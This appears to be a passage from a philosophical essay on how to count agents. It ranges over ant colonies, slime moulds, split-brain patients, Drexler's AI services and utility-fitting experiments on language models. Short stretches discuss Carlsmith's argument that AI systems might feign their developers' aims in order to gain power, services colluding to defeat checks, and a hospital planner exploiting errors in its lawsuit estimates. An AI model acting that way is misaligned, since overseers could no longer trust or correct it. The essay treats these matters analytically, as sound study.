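Bayne also objects that the theory is circular. According to Rovane, a thought is mine if I ought to take it into account when I deliberate. But the natural answer to which thoughts I ought to take into account is "mine", which is what the theory was supposed to explain. *Rationality and Synchronic Identity* starts from a similar problem. It is irrational for one agent to believe both a claim and its denial, but not for two agents to disagree, so we have to know who counts as one agent before we can apply the rule against contradictory beliefs. The paper's solution is to accept that there are vastly more agents than we usually notice.

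Rovane can answer that a shared project sets the boundary, so the professors' thoughts about the degree belong together because they all bear on that project. One can then ask who took on the project. A more modest, causal answer is that two beliefs belong to the same agent if discovering a conflict between them tends to lead to a change in one of them. This avoids the circle and can be tested. Rovane would reject it, though, because people can be committed to consistency even if they have little tendency to achieve it.

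In *Rationality and persons*, Rovane (2004) holds that persons must have full reflective rationality. Weak-willed people can meet this standard, because they reproach themselves, but infants and most animals can't. The standard may suit persons, but it is much too high for agents in general.

### Agency without a stable utility function

Ainslie, Korsgaard and Bratman all allow for an agent with no stable utility function. Ainslie assumes that preferences reverse and treats consistency as something people learn, for instance by making it a rule to discount money exponentially. If an agent has to achieve a stable pattern of choice, it must be able to exist without one. For Korsgaard, an agent needs a way to settle what its body will do and a life whose stages depend on one another, and neither requires a single ranking of outcomes. Bratman's theory fits Sartre's young man, who can carry out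 a plan even though he has no ranking of his two options.

Rovane's theory is stricter. An agent doesn't need to have one consistent ranking, but it must be committed to forming one. Someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album, and sees no need to, would not meet this requirement. That seems too demanding, since the money-pump arguments don't show that such a person is making a mistake. It would be enough to require a commitment to resolving conflicts that interfere with what the agent is trying to do.

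Suppose the accountant wanted to save money every Monday and spend it every Tuesday, and remembered nothing from one day to the next. She couldn't make personal rules or plans, and it would be reasonable to count a different agent each day. Giving her the same preferences every day wouldn't make these agents one, because two strangers with exactly the same preferences are still two agents. If she could remember Monday's decision on Tuesday and take it into account, there would be much more reason to count one agent, even if she then decided to spend the money.

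## Evidence from ants, slime moulds and divided brains

Biologists can remove a single worker from an ant colony and give it the same choice as the colony, but nobody can do the equivalent with one of the accountant's wishes. They have mostly used ants of the genus *Temnothorax*, which live in hollow acorns and cracks in rock and have to move when their nest breaks. In some species, a colony of 50 to 200 ants fits inside one nutshell.

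### Ants and their colonies

Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, tested whether a group can avoid mistakes that its members make. They gave ants a difficult choice between two nest sites, sometimes adding a decoy, a third site that was plainly unattractive. Isolated ants switched their preference between the first two sites depending on their experience of the decoy. Whole colonies kept the same preference with or without the decoy.

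The standard of coherence here is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which in studies of choice means that adding a third option shouldn't change the preference between the first two. (Arrow's condition of the same name is different.) An animal that gave every nest a fixed number and picked the highest would always meet this standard, because adding a decoy wouldn't change the other nests' numbers. In this test, the colony chose as if it had a utility function over nests, and the single ant did not.

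Susan Edwards and Pratt had found the same steadiness in colonies two years earlier. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes how they offered 26 colonies a choice between a dark nest with a large entrance and a bright nest with a small one. Ants like darkness and small entrances, and the colonies split about evenly. Adding a decoy with a small entrance and an even brighter interior should have made the bright nest look better by comparison, but it had no detectable effect. If each colony chose once in each condition, though, chance could easily have shifted the split by ten percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

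The colony's method, described in *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants*, explains much of its steadiness. A scout that finds a suitable site slowly leads a nestmate there. The recruit inspects the site and may then recruit others. Ants recruit faster to better sites, so the numbers there grow faster. Once enough ants are inside (a quorum), the scouts switch to carrying their nestmates and the brood, and most of the colony soon follows.

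Suppose each site starts with one scout, the number of ants doubles every ten minutes at a good site and every twenty at a poor one, and the quorum is 20 ants. The good site reaches the quorum after about 43 minutes and the poor one after about 86, so the colony moves to the better nest even if no ant has seen both. If hardly any ants recruit others to a decoy site, it may waste a few scouts' time, but it doesn't change which of the other sites gains ants faster. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a model in which ants only accept or reject each site, and this rule is enough to reproduce the choices of real colonies.

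A lone ant has to compare nests herself. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* (Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik, 2018) reports how long lone ants and colonies took to move into nests that differed only in entrance size. Lone ants took longer with two nests than with one, as expected if they were comparing the two. Colonies took less time with two, as expected if the nests were in a race and the faster one set the colony's time. The evidence for both differences was weak (p = 0.04 for each), and neither the comparison model nor the race model fitted all the data. In earlier work with four good nests and four poor ones, lone ants chose almost at random, while colonies chose as well as they did between two nests.

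Colonies don't always choose better than lone ants. Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, had colonies and lone ants pick the darker of two nests and varied how much the nests differed. Colonies did better than lone ants when the nests were similar, but worse when the difference was obvious. In the easiest tests, lone ants chose correctly 90% of the time and colonies 80%, according to Yong (2013), in *Madness of Crowds*. The race between sites explains this too, because with the figures above, the poor site wins if scouts find it more than 43 minutes before the good one, however much better the good one is.

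Colonies and lone ants also differ in how long they take to choose a nest. *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* (2019) reports that lone ants, like people, took longer to choose when the options were similar in quality. This is a poor use of time, because the choice then matters less. Colonies decided faster when the nests were similar.

The lone ant in all these experiments is in an unnatural position, because workers rarely decide anything by themselves and evolution has shaped them to contribute to the colony's choice. An ant inside a colony typically assesses only one site, so she seldom makes the comparison that misleads her when she is alone. The colony may therefore avoid the error more than it corrects it. Either way, the colony's preferences are not simply its members' preferences on a larger scale, and nobody could have predicted its steadiness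 by studying one ant at a time. Ismael contrasted minds with termite colonies, which have no shared map. The number of ants in a nest combines many separate inspections into one quantity that every scout there can respond to, although it is not a map either.

### A single cell that behaves like a committee

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is one cell without a brain. It can grow to 900 square centimetres and contain millions of nuclei. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) describes it as a mass of tiny units that expand and contract. Units that touch food pulse faster and become more fluid, while units in bright light stiffen. Each unit draws its neighbours towards its own rhythm. As a result, the fluid inside, and eventually the whole mould, flows towards food and away from light.

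In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) offered slime moulds portions of oatmeal that differed in strength and lighting. The moulds' preferences were transitive but not independent of irrelevant alternatives. Given a 3% mixture in the dark and a 5% mixture in bright light, they chose each about equally often. When the experimenters added a 1% mixture in the dark, the moulds mostly ignored it, but 80% now chose the 3% mixture and only about 20% the 5%, according to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*. A fixed score for each food cannot explain why adding a third option changed the choice between the first two.

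The colony and the mould both decide through many small interactions, yet a decoy sways only one of them. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) offers an explanation based on a mathematical model in which the more support an option has, the more it attracts. If newcomers join in proportion to existing support, an option with 60 supporters against 40 attracts 60% of them. If they join in proportion to the square of that support, the same option attracts 3,600/(3,600 + 1,600), or about 69%, and a small early lead can decide the outcome. The ideal feedback strength for picking the best option also depends on how many options there are, so a group tuned for two options will choose differently among three.

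Nicolis and colleagues suggest that feedback is strong in the mould, whose tubes thicken quickly once fluid flows through them, and weak in *Temnothorax* ants, which lead one nestmate at a time. This is plausible but unsettled. Reid, who compared moulds with ants in a maze, thinks the mould probably relies on feedback less than the ants did. Reid's ants were a different species, which lays scent trails, so both suggestions could be right.

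The mould also shows how the number of agents can change while their preferences stay the same. A piece cut from it reorganises within minutes into an independent mould. The two moulds are clones and may like the same foods, but each now moves by itself. Moulds can also fuse. In one experiment that Reid describes, researchers got some moulds used to crossing a repellent bridge, then let them fuse with moulds that had never encountered it. The part that then led the way across was as likely to come from the inexperienced mould as from the experienced one. The experimenters described this as one mould learning from another. Reid objects that there was only one mould after the fluids had mixed, and this seems right, since one half's past experience now affected what the other half did.

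### Patients with divided brains

In the 1960s Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others began to study people whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the brain's two hemispheres, to control severe epilepsy. Each hemisphere receives what the eyes see on the opposite side and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people only the left hemisphere can talk. When the experimenters flashed a picture on the left, a patient would often say that nothing had appeared, while the left hand picked out the matching object.

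Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. From a set of pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the chicken went with the claw and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that invents reasons for actions it didn't start. The case shows that a person's explanation of an action can differ from its actual cause. It is weaker evidence about people with intact brains, because their talking hemisphere would have received information about the snow.

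Sometimes the hands conflict, as when a patient wants to wear one garment and a hand reaches for another. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* points out that such patients still identify with one body. They find the hand a nuisance and don't report that anyone else is moving it, so these cases are not clear examples of the several persons in one human being that Rovane describes.

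Sperry thought each hemisphere had its own conscious experience. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this with results from two patients. Both could report whether something had appeared, and where, across their whole field of vision. They did about equally well whether they answered in speech, with the left hand or with the right. But they couldn't compare a shape on one side with a shape on the other. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had divided perception but left one conscious agent.

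Several researchers doubted this. Lukas Volz, Gazzaniga and others replied that one hemisphere can give the other hints, for instance by moving the eyes or head slightly, and that each has some control over the hand on its own side. Michael Corballis and others pointed to deeper connections that the surgeons had left in place.

These replies are better objections to a single consciousness than to a single agent. The stranded bus passengers came to act as a group by talking, with no nerve fibres between them. If hints between the hemispheres are quick and reliable enough for either hand to act on what either hemisphere sees, they may partly replace the missing fibres.

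de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, set out what researchers from both sides could agree on. The operation breaks up much of perception and attention, but the control of action seems to remain largely unified. They considered the evidence insufficient to decide whether consciousness is divided.

Pinto, Villa and colleagues then tested one of the patients again in *Visual integration across fixation* (2023). He was no better than chance at judging whether shapes on opposite sides matched, though he was very confident in his answers. In a second experiment, he could use a signal on one side to decide what to do with a shape he had seen on the other. Based on this single patient, Pinto and colleagues suggest that the operation cuts a fast, automatic route between the hemispheres and leaves a slower one that works when the patient has to think deliberately. In 2025 Tyler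 Santander and colleagues reported from brain scans that a small remnant of fibres at the back of the corpus callosum can keep activity in the two hemispheres integrated, so a nearly complete cut may have very different effects from a complete one.

The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argues in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* (2018) that a split-brain patient is one person but contains two thinkers, each an agent with its own experiences and intentions. Each thinker uses "I" for the whole human being and doesn't recognise itself as one of two. This account explains the laboratory results well but is less convincing about everyday life, where patients cook, shop and talk to their families with little sign of two agents.

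Jørgensen and colleagues' causal test suggests why both descriptions are tempting. If you move a cup in front of a patient who is free to look around, both hemispheres soon have the information, and a model with one decision-maker predicts what the patient will do. That model can fail when you flash a picture to one side for a fraction of a second. Similarly, the actor and critic acted as one agent only while the critic kept up with changes in the rewards. The number of agents in a patient may therefore depend on which changes the model has to cover.

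### A learner with a module for each need

In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), Zack Dulberg and colleagues used a computer simulation to test one reason why natural selection might not favour brains with a single goal. Their learners moved around a grid to find resources and had to keep several bodily quantities near fixed levels. One kind had a single neural network, trained on one reward that combined all its needs. The other had a separate network, or module, for each need. Each module scored the possible moves for its own need, and the learner took the move with the highest total score.

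The modular learners coped better when the environment changed and when the number of needs increased. They also explored more without being told to, because their different needs kept drawing them to different places. The simulation shows that having parts with separate goals can help a system meet its needs as a whole. But the networks were small and the worlds simple, so a larger single network might not have the same difficulties.

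Adding up the modules' scores can also go badly wrong, as Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars had explained in 2003. Suppose a robot stands one step from food and one step from water and can have only one of them. Each is worth 10 to its own module and nothing to the other, and a step's delay reduces a reward's value to 0.9 of what it was. If each module assumes that it will get its way on the next move, the totals are

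go to the food: 10 + 0 = 10

go to the water: 0 + 10 = 10

stay put: 0.9 × 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 18.

The robot stays put, and it does so again on every later move for the same reason. Russell and Zimdars showed that the problem disappears if each module learns from what the whole robot actually does. The food module then learns that waiting doesn't lead to food, and lowers its score for waiting. The modules can keep their separate goals, but each module's predictions have to account for how the others affect the robot's actions.

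### Whether consistent choice is a sign of agency

The ant experiments and Latty and Beekman's slime mould experiments mostly measure whether choices are consistent. Consistency is a poor test of agency, since even Shah's twitching robot maximises a utility function. A lone ant's choices may not fit any utility function, but she remembers the sites she has visited, compares them and carries the brood to the one she chooses.

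Inconsistent choices are not always mistakes. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal that gets food as fast as possible can violate both transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the options it has now carry information about what will be available later. An option can also serve as insurance. Suppose a hungry bird can go to a bush that always has a few berries or to a tree that has many or none. If these are its only options and an empty tree would mean starving, it should choose the bush. Adding some poor food that will still be there tomorrow can reverse that preference, even if the bird never eats it, because the bird can then survive finding the tree empty.

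We learn more by changing the circumstances and seeing whether a system finds another way to the same result. When researchers offered slime moulds eleven foods, none with the right balance of protein and carbohydrate, the moulds spread themselves over several and came close to the right balance overall. Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025) found in *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* that when longhorn crazy ants carry a large piece of food home, other ants clear small debris from the path ahead. This shortens the journey, and the ants that do it don't need first-hand knowledge of the food. Each of these ants may be following a simple rule, but the colony clears obstacles before the load reaches them. Experimenters could test how flexible this behaviour is by adding obstacles that the usual rule doesn't handle.

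Consistency is even less useful for counting agents, because two agents can have exactly the same preferences. To find out whether two hemispheres work as one agent, experimenters have to show something to one hemisphere and see whether the hand controlled by the other can act on it.

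## Whether a system of separate AI services is an agent

The two hemispheres of a brain share one body, which can do only one thing at a time, but engineers can divide an AI system's work among separate programs that have different objectives, or none, and that run only when someone needs them. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that a collection of such programs could become superhuman across an indefinitely wide range of tasks without being a single agent.

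Drexler calls the programs services. Each performs a limited task, such as translating a page, and then stops. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep taking on new kinds of work. If a coordinated pool of services could do theoretical physics, discuss any task, and design spacecraft and better AI systems, most people would probably say general AI had arrived.

According to Drexler, people who discuss AI safety have widely assumed that a system of rational AIs would act as one agent. The assumption matters because if a service that checks designs is in effect the same agent as the service that produced them, its approval is worth very little.

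### Rationality can be trivial

One argument for the assumption is that a very capable system would satisfy the axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and therefore maximise expected utility. This might seem to imply that it would have large plans for the world.

Drexler replies that it is easy to satisfy the axioms without having any such plans. A program satisfies them if it never does anything, if it values all outcomes equally, or if it acts only once, because a single choice can't be inconsistent with another. A translation program is a fixed function that returns the same English for the same German. Greater intelligence would improve the English but wouldn't give the program any preference about what happens to the page afterwards. Similarly, each time a self-driving car steers, it could consult a superhuman model of what people would approve of, and the model would only be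 making predictions.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers ambition from consistency, but it doesn't show that a system isn't an agent, since agents can satisfy the axioms too. A better reason to doubt that the translator is an agent is that it fails the causal test for a non-trivial agent, since it would keep giving the same outputs if everything around it worked differently. But a collection of services might pass that test even if most of its members fail.

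### Parts that compete

Drexler points out that a collection of rational services need not maximise anything. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of several agents, and rational agents can produce a result that is worse for all of them than some alternative.

Suppose two services share a computer, and each can request a little processing time or a lot. If both request a little, each scores 3. If both request a lot, the computer slows down and each scores 1. If only one requests a lot, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so two rational services will each request a lot and score 1. A single agent that made both requests and gave the two scores equal weight would request a little each time, for a total score of 6.

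Both scores would be higher if each service asked for a little, so the pair doesn't maximise any utility function that rises with both. But if agents don't need utility functions, this can't settle whether a collection of services is an agent. Drexler concludes only that such a collection is not equivalent to a utility-maximising agent, and the argument supports that well.

Services that compete are harder to regard as one agent. One service may propose designs for a bridge while another looks for faults in them, and the client benefits because the two don't cooperate. Drexler also mentions generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network makes fake pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones, so that each has to improve as the other does. He concludes that it isn't useful to regard competing services as one agent, let alone one that plans ahead.

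The parts of a system can compete while the whole pursues a goal. At a newspaper, a reporter may want to print a story that the lawyer wants to drop. The editor decides, and the newspaper goes on trying to inform its readers without being sued. The argument from internal parts is not enough to show this, because it doesn't cover parts that compete and have no common goal.

In the bridge example, one AI service proposes designs, another criticizes them, and the client reads both the designs and the criticisms and picks a design. Without the client, no design would be chosen or built. The services are therefore not an agent by themselves, although the client and the services together may be. If engineers replaced the client with a program that chose a design, ordered the steel and changed the order when a test beam sagged, there would be good reason to call the whole system an agent, even though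 the proposer and the critic would still compete.

Drexler adds that designers can prevent services from colluding. He argues, for example, that a fixed function can't negotiate or adapt its behaviour to suit another agent. This is true of a translator that sees one sentence at a time. But a fixed function can negotiate if its input includes the earlier messages, because it can respond differently to different offers. A chatbot can do this even if nobody has updated it for months. To prevent collusion, designers would also have to limit what each service sees.

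### Dealing with one member and not another

Drexler's most fundamental objection is that an outsider dealing with several agents can choose which to talk to, and can go to a competitor. Treating the group as one agent removes this choice, so the single-agent model has a different structure from the multi-agent model.

Suppose two services bid for a printing job, one at $100 and the other at $95. The client shows the lower bid to the first service, which then lowers its own to $90. A single seller wouldn't bid against itself, so anyone who modeled the two services as one seller would predict the wrong price.

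But outsiders can also choose whom to deal with inside a company. A customer may get a discount from the sales department that the accounts department would have refused. You need to know about both departments to predict the discount, but if you run a rival company and want to know whether this one will open a shop in your town, you can probably ignore the departments. Drexler is right that the models are not equivalent, but the single-agent model may still be accurate for some purposes.

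### How services could become an agent

Drexler accepts that people could combine services into an agent, including the kind of single, general agent that worries safety researchers. He also considers it a real concern that agents could emerge among services without anyone intending it, because evolution produced powerful agents from simpler ancestors.

Richard Ngo thinks this is likely. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argues that powerful services will be hard to make safe individually, while weak ones will be hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

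Many tasks are hard to divide between separate services. To write the comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it while writing. It isn't clear how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the comments. Ngo accepts that AI systems can have modules, but doubts that modules with jobs people can specify or understand will do as well as ones that a system learns for itself. If a "service" could be anything that does useful computation, each lobe of the human brain would count as one, but the brain would still be an agent.

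Someone or something also has to combine the services for each new task. Ngo imagines an overseer service doing this. It would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out long plans. If the overseer had goals, it could use the other services to pursue them. Ngo expects Drexler to reply that the overseer could itself consist of limited services. They would then disagree about whether such an overseer could compete with a unified one.

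Companies may also remove people from the process. If a chief executive can't improve on the strategy one AI recommends or the way another carries it out, Ngo sees no reason for the company to keep the chief executive. The services might then merge into a system with an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

These are mainly predictions about what people will build, so they don't contradict Drexler's logical point that a collection of services need not be an agent. That point holds even if competition tends to turn such collections into agents.

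Ngo also expected services that need similar abilities to merge, because people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give some support for this in *From AGI to ASI*, observing that specialisation in present groups of AI systems is often superficial. Developers give different instructions to a general model, and the gains in efficiency often come from working in parallel. This is evidence for general abilities, but it doesn't show that the copies of the model form one agent, since separate agents can have the same abilities.

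### Degrees of integration

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses intelligence in groups as well as in individuals. His examples of collective intelligence include firms, gossip networks, countries and humankind as a whole, according to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024). He also says that a loose collective could become a single intellect as its parts become more integrated. In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*, he suggests that the internet, at first only the backbone of a "loosely integrated collective superintelligence", might one day house a unified superintelligence.

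If integration comes in degrees, there may be no exact moment at which a collection of services becomes an agent. Drexler could accept this and still hold that the two are different. But a system could then stop being a mere collection even while its services kept their separate names and jobs.

Whether the system counts as an agent can also depend on how quickly it has to respond. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, an American chain of shops. An employee can react as fast as anyone else, but the company does no new thinking in those few seconds. It spent months or years working out the procedures that put the employee there. The thief is therefore dealing only with the employee, but if a gang robs the chain every week, the company will eventually have time to respond.

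The parts of a system must communicate to be integrated. *Superminds Test* (2026) defines collective intelligence as a group's ability to outperform its best member working alone. It points out that if agents never read one another's outputs, they are equivalent to the same number of separate agents, however capable each is.

A system can do better than its best member without being an agent, though. Suppose three services estimate the weight of a parcel as 90, 100 and 116 grams, and it weighs 102. Their average is exactly right, so the three together beat the best of them, but this only took averaging, and nothing in the arrangement is trying to do anything with the parcel.

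### Intelligence as a resource

Drexler's essay *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, explains why people expect an intelligent system to be an agent. Every intelligence they knew of came from biological evolution, which selects whole organisms that survive and reproduce. AI developers instead select designs, training methods and the numbers inside a network for how well they perform tasks. An AI system's survival isn't part of that standard, so Drexler thinks a drive to survive won't arise by default.

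On this view, intelligence is a resource that people can direct. One application may use dozens of models for brief tasks, with no lasting entity behind them. Drexler describes the usual behaviour of present systems as "responsive agency", meaning they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role. Knowledge can also last without a lasting self, because a fleet of machines can share what each has learned and keep it after individual machines are gone.

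Drexler compares this kind of selection to breeding domestic animals to be useful and pleasant. The comparison supports the claim that AI systems won't necessarily behave like wild animals. But a sheepdog is still an agent. Breeding changed what dogs want and how they respond to people, without removing their ability to pursue goals.

For large projects, Drexler recommends an arrangement that human organisations already use. Some systems propose plans, people choose among them, other systems carry out limited tasks, and others monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. This is a sensible way to keep people in control, but it is also very close to what makes a company an agent on List and Pettit's account, since the organisation represents its situation, has aims and acts on both. So the arrangement still produces an agent, though one that includes people and leaves the important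 decisions to them.

Drexler says that AI systems can and do pursue goals. Some learn goal-directed patterns from human writing, for example. He claims only that very capable systems can exist without being autonomous agents, and one possible design is enough to establish that. Ngo's points about competition apply to the separate question of which designs companies will choose.

### Splitting agency into functions

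The resource view assumes that a system can be good at planning without wanting anything. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, drawing on Drexler's work, clarify this by dividing agency into four functions. An agent has goals, knows the relevant facts about its situation, can plan, and can act on its plans. For example, a person making tea wants a cup, knows where the kettle is, plans to go downstairs, and has the legs and hands to get there and make it.

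Different people can supply these functions. A patient goes to a doctor, who runs tests and prescribes pills to take at home. The patient supplies the goal of getting well and takes the pills, while the doctor supplies most of the knowledge and the plan. The doctor has goals too, but a good doctor sets many of them aside while deciding what to prescribe.

With software, the division can go further. A text file could store the goal, a database could describe the situation, a language model could write the plan, and another program could send the e-mails and place the orders. The text file is not an agent, and perhaps none of the other pieces is either. But once more software passes information between them, the whole system may well be an agent. This division therefore shows how planning can exist without goals and how someone could build an agent entirely from parts that aren't agents.

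The functions may be hard to keep apart in practice. A doctor can't decide which tests to run without knowing something about the patient's goals, because a test that only helps prepare for surgery is pointless for someone who would refuse surgery. Developers who train a powerful planner may also give it goals by accident. But people, at least, can plan for goals they don't have. For example, a homeowner can work out how a burglar would get in so as to choose a better lock.

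### Whether goals are more than patterns of behaviour

A system can keep its goal in a text file, which suggests that a mind might also have one part that stores a goal and another that pursues whatever is stored there. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) calls the view that goals are basic in this way "goal realism" and rejects it. The paper favours "goal reductionism", the view that an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that people say it has a goal when that neatly summarises what the habits do.

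Belrose and Pope were responding to a report by Joe Carlsmith on whether AI systems might pretend to share their developers' aims in order to gain power later. One argument in the report is that far more goals would lead a system to do this than would not. They object that counting possible goals is a bad way to predict which one a system will have, especially if goals are only summaries of behaviour.

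The main example is a program that plans operations for a hospital. A language model suggests several plans, a second program estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The goal of avoiding lawsuits doesn't fully explain what the system does, because its choice also depends on which plans the language model tends to suggest. If it could search through an enormous number of plans, it would probably find ones that exploit mistakes in the estimates, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital into cancelling all surgery.

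The example shows that a number a system tries to minimise needn't be a good description of its goal. The number still helps to cause the system's behaviour, even if it isn't the whole goal. If engineers replaced the lawsuit estimates with estimates of how long patients would take to recover, the same search would choose different plans.

Belrose and Pope also argue that an agent's goals can't change unless its behaviour would change in some possible situation. They take this as a sign that behaviour is more basic than goals, but admit it isn't conclusive. A car's gear ratios also can't change without changing how it would drive on some road, but the gears help cause the driving and aren't a pattern in it.

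Carlsmith replied that the goals people represent to themselves clearly help to explain what they do. You buy a plane ticket to New York because you want to visit a friend there and know that the flight would take you. If the airline cancels the flight, you look for a train. If you then learn that your friend has moved to Boston, you stop looking at trains to New York and change your hotel booking too. One change in where you want to go alters many actions together, including some you have never performed before. A set of unconnected habits would be unlikely to change together in this way.

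This is a good reason to think that some goals are more than convenient summaries. It is compatible with reductionism in a broader sense, since the representation of New York presumably consists of many small changes in your brain. Belrose answered that the argument against goal realism was only a fallback, in case readers still thought counting possible goals was legitimate, and that the essay wasn't meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals.

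Reducing something usually explains it without removing it. Heat in a gas is the motion of its molecules, and hot steam still burns. But Belrose and Pope note that Alex Rosenberg and Paul and Patricia Churchland deny that mental states are really about anything, which would imply that nobody really has goals. That would rule out agency in the ordinary sense for undivided minds as well as for collections of services. Dennett's view, which Belrose and Pope also cite in support, keeps goals as real patterns in behaviour.

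Reductionism about goals also weakens part of the case against treating services as an agent. If a goal can consist of many small dispositions, a system can have a goal that none of its services has. Suppose an online shop uses separate services for pricing, advertising and stock, and none of them has profit as its objective. If someone cuts the advertising budget, the other two services carry on as before and profits fall, there is little reason to call the shop's software an agent. But suppose that, in response to the cut, the pricing service lowers prices on goods that customers already search for, the stock service orders more of them, and profits recover. If the software also finds other ways to restore profits after a supplier fails or a rival opens, then the software as a whole is pursuing profit.

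## Evidence from language models and teams of them

Drexler argued that an AI system can be very capable without having stable goals of its own. Experiments can help show whether existing systems have such goals. Most of these experiments use language models, programs that learn to predict text from an enormous body of writing and then get further training to answer questions and carry out tasks. The people who wrote that text disagreed about many things, so it wouldn't be surprising if a model's choices had no consistent pattern.

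### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked which outcome the model would prefer, and it had to answer A or B. Because the order of the options can affect the answer, they asked each question several times in each order and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

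They then looked for utilities that would fit these frequencies. If each outcome had one fixed number, the model would always choose the same way, which it doesn't. So they let each outcome's utility vary randomly around an average, along a bell curve. If outcome x has average utility μₓ and variance σₓ², then

P(the model chooses x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve falls below z. Suppose the parrot averages 1, a goldfish averages 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

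The fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. The largest models' preferences formed cycles in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. A model that answered at random would produce cycles in a quarter of them, because three comparisons can come out in eight ways and two are cycles. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to their expected utility. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

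This is good evidence that the models' answers follow a pattern, but a utility function that fits them well at one time may not fit them later. One of the models, GPT-4o, discounted delayed payments along a curve close to Ainslie's hyperbola, and discounting of that shape leads to preference reversals like the accountant's.

### Outcomes that get better by degrees

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used some of the same outcomes for a harder test. They turned each outcome into a "ladder" of seven versions that differ in one respect and get steadily better. A ladder about debt, for example, would run from ruinous debt to very little. A language model wrote the ladders, people checked them, and a second model tested whether the steps were in the right order. Of the 146 ladders, 100 remained after these checks.

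The researchers compared every step with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. If a model chooses the fourth step over some other outcome half the time, it should choose the fifth step over that outcome at least as often. Each ladder and comparison outcome therefore gives seven win rates, which pass the test if they never fall:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

Ajayi and colleagues score each model by the share of its 3,000 series that are strictly monotonic. For example, the series 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90 passes, but it would fail if the fifth number were 0.45, because that is lower than the fourth. They tested several models with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering).

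| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The 16 versions tested averaged 59.5%. Reasoning greatly improved the scores of every GPT-5.4 model but lowered GLM-4.5-Hybrid's. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, but three sizes of one model are too few to establish a trend. The stronger models released since then may score differently.

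When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. So a model's preferences may form a cycle, in which it prefers the fifth step to the fourth, the fourth to some other outcome, and that outcome to the fifth.

This can be true even though Mazeika and colleagues found hardly any cycles, partly because a single dip makes a whole series fail. If each of the six steps up a ladder had an independent 92% chance of not lowering the win rate, only about 61% of series would pass.

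Another reason is that steps on a ladder are close together, while outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 are usually far apart. If three outcomes have average utilities of 0, 2 and 4, each with a variance of 0.5, the formula above implies that comparing them in pairs produces a cycle about 0.05% of the time. With averages of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 and the same variance, the figure is about 23%. The two studies are therefore compatible. The models have a rough ranking that predicts most of their choices, but it doesn't reliably predict choices between outcomes with similar utilities.

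The ladder test also has a weakness, because a model that chose the ladder's outcome at every step would pass with a flat series. Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest for monotonicity, but only 58% of its series showed a statistically clear rise, the lowest figure of all. Reasoning also made clear rises less common in all three GPT-5.4 models. Some of the benefit of reasoning may therefore come from making the models more decisive, so that a small improvement in one outcome no longer affects the choice.

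Ajayi and colleagues found the lowest scores on religion and personal freedom. They suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in the text they learned from. This is plausible, but only one ladder was about religion and only three were about personal freedom. Failing the test also wouldn't show that a model isn't an agent, because the coffee drinker's preferences form a cycle too.

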